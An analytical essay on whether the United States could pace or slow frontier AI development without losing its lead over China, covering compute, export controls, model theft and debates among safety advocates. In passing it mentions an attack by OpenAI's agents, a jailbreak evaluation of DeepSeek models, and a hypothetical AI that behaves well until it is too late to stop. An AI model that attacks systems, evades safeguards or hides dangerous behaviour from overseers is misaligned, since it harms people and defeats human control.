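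### Recursive self-improvement

All these estimates measure the lead in months and treat each month as roughly equal. Recursive self-improvement could make that misleading. If AI made AI research several times faster, the leader could make what is now a year's progress in a few months, and a short delay could then matter more than a long one did before.

Many supporters of pacing are thinking of a slowdown from that faster speed. According to Fist and Khan, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, quotes Dean Ball, who signed the letter, as saying that he and most of the signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's.

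Suppose that recursive self-improvement would triple the speed of American progress, but a speed limit holds it to double today's speed. If Chinese developers continue at today's speed, the American lead still grows by a month every month. But if they reach triple speed, a seven-month lead disappears in seven months. The effect of a speed limit on the lead therefore depends mainly on whether China could automate AI research soon after the United States.

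The chip shortage makes that harder. Parrack estimates that a Chinese laboratory would do research at about half the speed of an American one even if its models were as good, and at first they would be worse. But in that situation the compute advantage would protect the American lead only if the United States used it, and a limit on how fast American companies improve their own systems would give up part of it when it was worth most.

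The United States would also have trouble knowing what China was doing. Amodei compares a speed limit on AI self-improvement to the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. The New Indian Express replies that satellites can count missiles, but that from outside, a data centre training a better model looks the same as one answering questions. American officials might not learn that the lead was shrinking until a strong Chinese model appeared.

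The forum post *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* raises the possibility that using up the lead now would leave less of it for later. If the most dangerous period is still to come, it may be better to save the lead for it. Amodei thinks a slowdown should start now. He says that one in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time, whereas today's models are very useful to study.

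### A slowdown lasting years

The estimates become less favourable to the United States as a slowdown gets longer, because China's supply of chips would grow. If American laboratories kept their compute constant while Chinese ones doubled theirs every year, the 16-to-one American advantage would fall to eight-to-one after one year and four-to-one after two, and would be gone after four. The United States would lose 3.25 months of lead each year even if Chinese laboratories never became more efficient. The doubling rate is an assumption, but any steady growth in China's compute would eventually eliminate the advantage.

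Paul Triolo, a partner at a consulting firm, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Alibaba's chief executive said the company was already training its next Qwen models on its own chips, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). Memory is a tighter limit. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reported that the Chinese manufacturer CXMT has begun to make a type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but that only a fifth of its output is usable.

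Tighter controls could offset part of the lead lost to a slowdown. The same article reports an Institute for Progress estimate that smuggled chips supply a fifth of China's compute, on top of the quarter or so that Chinese companies rent abroad. If China lost both, the American lead would grow by just under three months, using the institute's conversion from compute to time. That is almost as much as the United States would lose by halving its compute, so Amodei's plan to restrict China while slowing down at home makes sense arithmetically. In practice the gain would be smaller at first, because chips already smuggled into China would stay there.

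Early signs suggest the rental rule is having an effect. A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its computing power abroad. Its next main model, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. Tencent's president said training of its models would slow down. But Hindustan Times lists ways around the rule, including renting through middlemen in Japan or Kazakhstan and bringing in H200 chips reportedly stockpiled in Hong Kong.

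These delays would make a short American slowdown safer in 2027, while Chinese laboratories were still adjusting. They are much weaker evidence about the safety of a slowdown in 2030. An open-ended pause by the United States alone would depend on China never solving its chip problem, and few people argue for one. Alexander says most people who want a full pause want it to be mutual.

### Theft of unreleased models

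A single theft could invalidate any of these estimates. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China could remove much of it overnight by stealing models or research secrets, and he says the leading labs are not on track to protect themselves against theft by a state.

The danger of theft is greatest for release delays. At present Chinese developers can use a new American model soon after it is finished, so stealing it gains them only a little time. If American companies held models back for six months longer, stealing one would gain Chinese developers six more months, and Chinese intelligence services would have more reason to attempt it. In the example where a delay increased the real gap to ten months, a theft would eliminate the entire gap.

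Limits on compute need not raise the value of theft in this way, because they do not build up a stock of secret models. Parrack argues that pacing would also give companies time to improve their security, though they would have to use the time for that. A thief would still need enough chips to run a stolen model widely, so the United States would keep its advantage in the number of copies it could run.

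### Revenue and users

ChinaTalk expects that American companies would lose some income if they released new models later, but that the money would not necessarily go to Chinese companies. Customers could keep using existing American models, and many might spend less until better ones appeared.

Chinese companies also start with less revenue and fewer users. China's six leading AI companies together earn about ten per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. Chinese companies lack the chips they would need to serve more customers. Open-weight models are an exception because customers can run them on their own American chips. A long release delay would therefore probably help China most in that market.

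The effect on investment could be more serious than the loss of customers. American companies pay for new chips partly out of revenue and partly with money from investors who expect more revenue later. If a slowdown made those investors doubtful, the companies would buy fewer chips, and the advantage that most of these estimates depend on would shrink. No one seems to have estimated the size of this effect. A cap on research compute alone, like the one Parrack suggests, should do less harm, because companies could use the spare chips to serve customers who are already waiting for more computing power.

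Smaller Chinese laboratories such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek are not profitable and must keep releasing new models to raise money, Hindustan Times reported. If a delay in American releases slowed their progress, some might run out of funds, though the state or a larger company could rescue them.

Leadership in everyday use depends less on having the newest model. According to an AFP report in The Korea Times, the founder of a Chinese education company said the new chip restrictions had barely affected businesses that build AI into their products. Those businesses could presumably keep spreading AI through the Chinese economy during an American slowdown too. Alexander describes China's strategy as accepting models a year or two behind and putting them to work faster in factories, robots and weapons. If a slowdown affected only the training of new American models, American businesses could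 still compete in putting existing models to use.

### What the laboratories' pauses in 2026 show

Parrack says that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026. He suggests that a steadier pace might avoid such setbacks, so pacing development could slow the United States little or not at all overall.

The pauses show that accidents cause serious delays, but not that a slower company would have avoided these accidents or lost less time. By Parrack's own figures, a laboratory that halved its research compute would lose about three and a half months of progress a year, so it would benefit overall only if it avoided setbacks at least that large. A milder slowdown, such as a few extra weeks of checks before each training run, could make up for the time it took much more easily.

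The pauses are a poor test of whether China catches up when American laboratories stop. Estimates of the gap rose between July and November, but a pause of a few weeks is too short to show up in measurements that are uncertain by a month or two, and Chinese laboratories also lost access to American models and rented chips that autumn. The pauses are evidence that one leading company can stop some of its work for weeks without an obvious loss of national position, but they give almost no information about a year-long slowdown across the whole American industry.

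## How AI safety advocates received the argument

People who worry about catastrophic risk from AI have good reason to welcome evidence that the United States could slow down and stay ahead of China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (late 2026) says its findings strengthen the case for American regulation even without an agreement with China. But safety advocates have drawn different conclusions. Some want tighter export controls before any slowdown, others have urged the United States to go faster, and others think the two countries must stop together.

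Forum posts, essays, interviews and company papers show how particular people reasoned, but not how many others agreed. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, the podcast's host recalls a conference in Berkeley where many discussions of AI policy, including some with technical staff at leading AI companies, started from the opposite premise, that China would never slow down.

### Advocates who saw a reason to slow down

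Eva_B (2023) made an unusually blunt version of the argument on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. *The AGI race between the US and China doesn't exist* argued that China had neither the resources nor the wish to compete for AGI by making language models larger. According to the post, export controls had cut China off from the chips and chipmaking machines it would need, and the Communist Party would not want a technology that nobody could reliably stop from mentioning Tiananmen Square. Eva_B wrote that American companies "should stop" accelerating if their reason was fear of a Chinese rival. The Foreign Affairs essay of the same year used similar evidence only to defend regulation.

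One commenter agreed that the United States would win if both countries raced, but expected China to respond to an American halt with "thanks, we'll go ahead without you". The commenter also found the post's reasoning odd for someone worried about AI, because if Chinese officials would notice and block a powerful system that was out of control, people elsewhere presumably would too, and there would be less to fear. One possible answer is that a dangerous system, unlike a chatbot that visibly breaks a censorship rule, might behave well until it was too late to stop. But then censorship would not protect anyone from the systems that most worry safety advocates.

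Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, based his argument only on the Chinese Communist Party's wish for control. Newsio's *China's AI balancing act* (2024) quotes him as saying that Beijing would have a reason not to build such systems "even if the U.S. didn't exist".

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, made a more limited claim. His article *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* criticised a report by a US government commission that urged the country to race to build AGI. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, had told Reuters that China was already racing towards it. Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the report's 793 pages, all in the recommendations, and asked why the commission would have left out solid evidence if it had any. He later stressed in the comments on *Why were we wrong about China and AI* that he had never claimed China was definitely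 not racing.

Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* that the companies racing were American. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he has also called the idea of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", because people who believe in such a race may bring it about.

By late 2026, with Chinese models only months behind, advocates could no longer plausibly say that China was not competing. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers in fields such as AI safety, instead said that Chinese companies were inventive and talented but could keep up only with American help. It told listeners who thought the United States couldn't slow down that this "might change your mind". It also called export controls one of the few measures that had given the United States more time.

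This version of the argument fits the success of Chinese models much better than the 2023 version. But if Chinese companies stay close because of American help, cutting off that help makes a slowdown safer, and many advocates have concluded that export controls should come first.

### Amodei's case for controls first

Dario Amodei described such a policy in a 2024 essay. According to Transformer, he proposed an "entente" of allied countries that would develop AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. Under this plan, authoritarian countries could share in AI's economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, but would otherwise face armed forces strengthened by superior AI.

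In early 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1, ChinaTalk asked Amodei how he had come to support export controls after he and others in the safety community had warned for years about racing. He replied that the two positions were compatible. He worried about a race between equals, in which each country would find it rational to keep going because every advance had economic and military value. He said one law could restrain all American companies, but no authority could bind both the United States and China.

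Amodei accepted the objection to regulation, calling the claim that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down "absolutely correct". He proposed that the United States enlarge its lead and then use part of it. It could enlarge the lead by speeding up or by holding China back, but speeding up would leave it less time to be careful. If controls put the United States two years ahead, he said, it might spend six months of that making its own systems safe. He added that the plan might prove futile.

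His example used a quarter of the lead. At that rate, a lead of seven months would allow less than two months of extra safety work, and the "extra year or two" he asked for in September 2026 would require a lead of four to eight years. He did not offer the quarter as a rule, but the comparison shows how much more delay he later wanted and how much the lead had shrunk.

The plan also depends on when powerful AI arrives. Amodei conceded that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but he thought this hardly mattered because he expected the critical period to come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. If powerful AI arrives in the 2040s instead, the lead from controls might already be gone.

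He also did not rule out cooperation. He thought treaties might make things ten per cent safer, but he did not think two competing powers would give up the technology without compelling evidence of danger. He told people who wanted a pause that their "number one task" was to produce that evidence. By September 2026 he was citing that summer's attack by OpenAI's agents as a reason to slow down, though he still wanted controls on China.

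### Anthropic's plan for 2028

Anthropic, Amodei's company, set out the policy at greater length in *2028* (May 2026), which describes two possible futures. In one, Washington tightens chip controls and blocks distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the other, Washington does neither, and Chinese developers are close behind or level.

Anthropic argues that the large lead would be safer because, in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without proper testing and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It also compares the two countries' current practices. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. When CAISI used a common technique for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with eight per cent for the American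 models tested.

Those figures are good evidence that Chinese companies protected their models less well against misuse, but they are little help in judging which country would better control a system that resisted its developers, because getting a model to refuse a criminal's request is a different problem.

Anthropic also expects a large lead to make AI safety talks with Beijing more productive, though that is uncertain. A government far behind may want an agreement to restrain the leader, but it may also suspect that the leader wants to make its advantage permanent, as Chinese commentators did after Amodei's September essay.

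Anthropic's three main recommendations were to close gaps in the controls on chips and chipmaking machines, deter distillation, and promote exports of American AI. None called for a slowdown. Amodei called for pacing four months later, so for most of this period Anthropic was asking for a bigger lead without saying publicly when it would use that lead.

The US government has since met one of Anthropic's requests. Anthropic had noted that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to restrict Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres, but that the Senate had not passed the bill. In November, the Commerce Department issued its own rule restricting that use.

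### Calls for speed and for a mutual pause

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognize the importance of AGI and wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake". Transformer reports that he called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy capacity to beat China.

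Aschenbrenner could accept that China was not racing in 2024 and still reject a slowdown, because his argument concerned what Beijing would do once it understood what was at stake. Evidence about current Chinese policy can't refute that. But a forecast that China will start racing does not show that American speed is the best response, since a dramatic American build-out might prompt China to race. Aschenbrenner also acquired a financial interest shortly after publishing the essay, when he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

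The size of the American lead matters much less to campaigners who want every country to stop. PauseAI, for example, seeks an international treaty to pause the most powerful systems. One LessWrong commenter wrote that the main danger was AI development in general and that the only lasting answer was to shut all of it down. On that view, an American victory would not protect anyone from a system that nobody could control.

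The evidence about what Chinese leaders want still bears on whether such a treaty is possible. Chips matter too, because governments could enforce a ban partly by controlling who gets them.

### Whether export controls feed the race

Advocates often claim both that China is behind because it lacks chips and that it isn't racing to build AGI, but these claims point to different policies. The first implies that export controls are working and that Washington should keep them. The second implies that the controls address a problem that hardly exists and may give Beijing a reason to start racing. Both claims can be true, since a country may be short of chips and also uninterested in AGI, but someone who relies on the second has less reason to support controls.

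This left people who shared a fear of superintelligence far apart. In May 2025, the blogger Zvi attacked the Trump administration for scrapping a Biden-era rule on exports of AI chips (*Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*, 2025). He disagreed with putting victory over China ahead of human survival, but wrote that if the government wanted to win the race, "the least we can do" was to try to win it. He mocked the argument that Washington should lift export controls because Chinese companies had nearly kept up despite the disadvantage the controls imposed.

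Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that this was a common mistake among safety advocates, who see an opponent doing something harmful badly and can't resist explaining how to do it well. He suggested that urging the government to win was "exactly the opposite" of what would encourage international cooperation. Another commenter defended Zvi, saying he was showing people who wanted to beat China that their goal required chip controls. The commenter added that Zvi believed people who wanted nobody to build superintelligence should support the controls too.

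Thane Ruthenis, a third commenter, welcomed American mistakes that slowed American companies, even if the chips went abroad. Ruthenis thought China had neither the will nor the motive to race and would use the chips less effectively or for something else. Ruthenis accepted that keeping chips in Western hands would make a future ban on AGI research easier to enforce, but would have given that up for a few more years before AGI. This reasoning looks weaker after Kimi K3. The White House says Moonshot trained the model on American chips in Thailand, so Chinese companies use such chips to approach the frontier, whatever they or their government think about AGI.

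Some evidence supports the claim that controls provoke China. Experts told AFP, in a report carried by The Korea Times, that the new restrictions gave Beijing a further incentive to develop its own advanced chips faster. Nvidia similarly argues for selling more chips to China, saying that customers it can't serve will turn to Huawei. Anthropic replies that Beijing began its big chip programmes years before the controls, and that those programmes had still not solved its chip shortage.

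Anthropic's reply shows that China wanted its own chips anyway, but the controls may still have affected how hard China tried and whether Beijing would trust an American offer to slow down together. Transformer's only direct evidence on trust is an anecdote. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in 2025. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening words about a race for "global dominance" made it hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. That complaint is about American rhetoric, which the US government could drop while keeping the controls.

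The AI safety researcher Sourbut had raised the problem of language earlier, in *Careless talk on US-China AI competition?* (2023). The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had written in a newsletter that "China" had made several efforts to get chips, including smuggling, buying chips just under the legal limit and investing in a domestic industry. Sourbut objected that different people and organisations had done these things, and saw no sign that one actor had coordinated them. Companies in the same country also compete for chips, and Google worries more about Microsoft's supply than about Alibaba's.

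Sourbut conceded that treating a country as a single actor might make sense if its government could quickly take over the talent, models and chips within its borders. But he thought governments were about as likely to calm a race as to worsen it, and that careless wording made them more likely to worsen it. His criticism applies equally to the slogan "China is not racing", which treats a cautious government and several ambitious companies as one actor.

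### The LessWrong dispute over failed predictions

The success of DeepSeek and other Chinese companies led to an argument on LessWrong in 2025 about what safety advocates had got wrong. *Why were we wrong about China and AI*, a pseudonymous post, accused the forum's members of consistently underestimating China and then failing to admit it, even though they prided themselves on revising their beliefs. It also asked how many of them had campaigned for a pause on the assumption that only Western companies mattered.

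The post listed predictions by well-known members and others. The table covers the claims specific enough to check, including one by the writer Gwern that came up in the replies.

| Claim | Who made it | How it has held up |
|---|---|---|
| There is "no appreciable risk" from non-Western countries | Connor Leahy, on a podcast in about 2023 | Wrong as a guide to the next two years |
| China lacks the chips to compete | Eva_B, 2023 | Right about the shortage, wrong that it would keep China out of the competition |
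| Beijing will shut down any powerful chatbot | Eva_B, 2023 | Wrong, since regulators have approved hundreds of AI services |
| China has no interest in reaching AGI through language models | Eva_B, 2023 | Wrong about several companies, unsettled about the government |
| There is no interest or investment in an AI arms race in China | Gwern, whom Lovely had cited | Weakened by large investments, though these remain far below American ones |

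Leahy, who co-founded the AI company Conjecture, answered that his remark had been accurate when he made it. He said that only American companies were driving the race then, and that others had since joined, as he had feared. He compared his critic to someone in 2008 mocking a person for having said in 2006 that there was no recession. This is a fair defense of his remark but not of the policy argument, because a pause lasts into the future. Anyone defending one needed to know whether other countries would become a risk, and Leahy did not warn in his remark that they soon might.

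Lovely denied having made a bad prediction. He said DeepSeek's success did not show that "China" was racing towards AGI, any more than OpenAI's success showed that the American government was. Asked what would change his mind, he suggested a government gathering large amounts of computing power into nationalised or contracted projects. But he conceded that Gwern's claim about the lack of interest and investment did "not hold up as well", and that DeepSeek had made the Communist Party more interested in AGI.

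Gwern's claim had a weak source. It drew on the physicist Steve Hsu's account of a visit to China, which Gwern took to describe a "quiet confidence" that the country could ignore the race and catch up a few years later. A commenter on *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower* checked the transcript and found that Hsu had described confidence that China would get its AI training done despite the chip war, which sounds much more like determination than indifference. In another discussion, *The State of Chinese AI*, Gwern (2024) offered an "extreme bear case" about the country explicitly for the sake of argument. Readers who wanted reassurance about China could easily mistake such speculation for reporting.

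The post's author also overreached, saying in the comments that China was now in the lead and that its leaders had turned out not to be concerned about stability and censorship. No Chinese model had led Epoch's index, and the censorship rules were still in force. When a commenter asked for evidence that Chinese developers wanted AGI and not just useful products, the author cited the quality of their models. The commenter replied that a company can want an excellent language model without believing in AGI.

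One defender of the old predictions said, largely correctly, that their two main premises were still true: China lacked computing power and its leaders preferred control. The mistake was to infer that China would stay far behind. Eva_B had not allowed for companies that could copy American work, find more efficient methods and satisfy the censors at once. Later versions of the argument, such as ChinaTalk's, start from the fact that Chinese companies follow American ones closely, so this mistake doesn't count against them. But the mistake is a reason to distrust confident claims about how Chinese companies would cope without American models.

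### Lobbying and funding

Advocates who think the race is exaggerated often point to who benefits from it. Transformer's article draws on a forthcoming paper about how technology companies have used fear of China in lobbying. The paper is by the article's author, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Transformer's editor and another researcher.

US technology companies and investors have cited competition with China when arguing against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests on powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on the White House's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the need to beat China in support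 of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI race* describes similar arguments against antitrust and privacy rules.

Some of the claims behind the lobbying have been unsound. Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

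Companies have kept arguing that restricting AI would help China. Around the release of Kimi K3, 25 companies, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, signed a letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, saying that such restrictions would hand the field to China. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that Anthropic did not sign. A political fund launched by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman has raised over $100 million to back candidates who favour the industry, and says it opposes policies that help China gain AI superiority.

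80,000 Hours found it telling that some of the people who warn most loudly about China also want to sell it chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said China was "nanoseconds behind" but wanted to sell it more of his products. David Sacks said every month of the American lead counted, but as a White House adviser he pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales. The New York Times found that he held stakes in 449 AI-related companies while shaping policy. Sacks says ethics officials approved this, though the White House's own lawyers issued the waivers.

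One possible defence of selling chips is that it keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. A company that profits from an argument may still be right. The lobbying record is a good reason to check industry claims about China, but the size of the gap and the number of chips have to be measured separately.

Safety advocates and their institutions also have ties to government and AI companies. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks and now called Coefficient Giving, funded RAND and CSET, where Helen Toner worked. It also funded fellowships that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. It gave OpenAI $30 million, and its former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. Transformer, citing WIRED, reports that people who had overlapped at CSET and a White House science office did much of the work on the Biden administration's 2022 chip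 controls.

Transformer discloses that the same foundation is its main funder and also funds the journalism centre where the article's author is a resident. The foundation has therefore supported both institutions close to the chip controls and an outlet that criticises the story used to justify them, so it is unlikely to be simply paying for agreement with one policy. But because these organisations share a funder, when they do agree, for instance that advanced AI is unusually dangerous, their agreement is not fully independent evidence.

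### Whether any lead would be large enough

Qian writes that the demand to get further ahead before slowing down will become "a permanent cudgel" against regulating the speed of AI unless someone confronts Americans' anxiety about China. She argues that this anxiety has more to do with psychology than with China's capabilities. When tests show Chinese models behind, worried Americans turn to China's electricity, its researchers, its popular open-weight models or its use of AI in industry, and treat each as proof that China may soon win. They also mistake China's official ambitions for achievements.

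Some evidence supports her view. Eric Schmidt opposed a pause in 2023 and a year later estimated the American lead at two or three years. Sacks thought in 2026 that it was six to nine months and said there was no time to lose. If people oppose slowing down whether the lead is years or months, extending it by a few months is unlikely to change their minds.

Someone who reads the measurements correctly can still reasonably fear that the American lead is too small. In June 2026 Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable by early 2027, and Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, replied that it "won't take that long", Mint reported. Even Musk's slower forecast would put the American lead at less than a year.

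Amodei is the clearest exception to Qian's claim. He wants democracies' lead to be as large as possible, yet he called for pacing when the lead was about seven months, before the November controls. His company, Anthropic, presented a lead of 12 to 24 months as what better controls could achieve. It did not promise to slow down on reaching that lead, so the figure does not answer Qian's question of how far ahead is far enough.

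The lead a country needs depends on the kind of slowdown. Testing rules that delay progress by a few days need almost no extra lead. By ChinaTalk's reasoning, a six-month release delay would leave the real gap about the same, so waiting for a bigger lead first would gain little. Only deep or lasting cuts in development require a lead much larger than today's, and for those a government could state in advance how small a gap it would accept. It would still have to trust its measurements of the gap and leave some margin for a theft or a sudden Chinese advance.

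That answers how much lead is needed, but people can still reject the answer. The controls of late 2026 may show whether Qian is right about the psychology. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, told AFP that the chip restrictions and the safeguards against distillation amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term, and analysts expect the gap between Chinese and American models to widen. If the gap reaches a year and the politicians who now call the lead too small still refuse even a short slowdown, the size of the lead was probably never their main objection.
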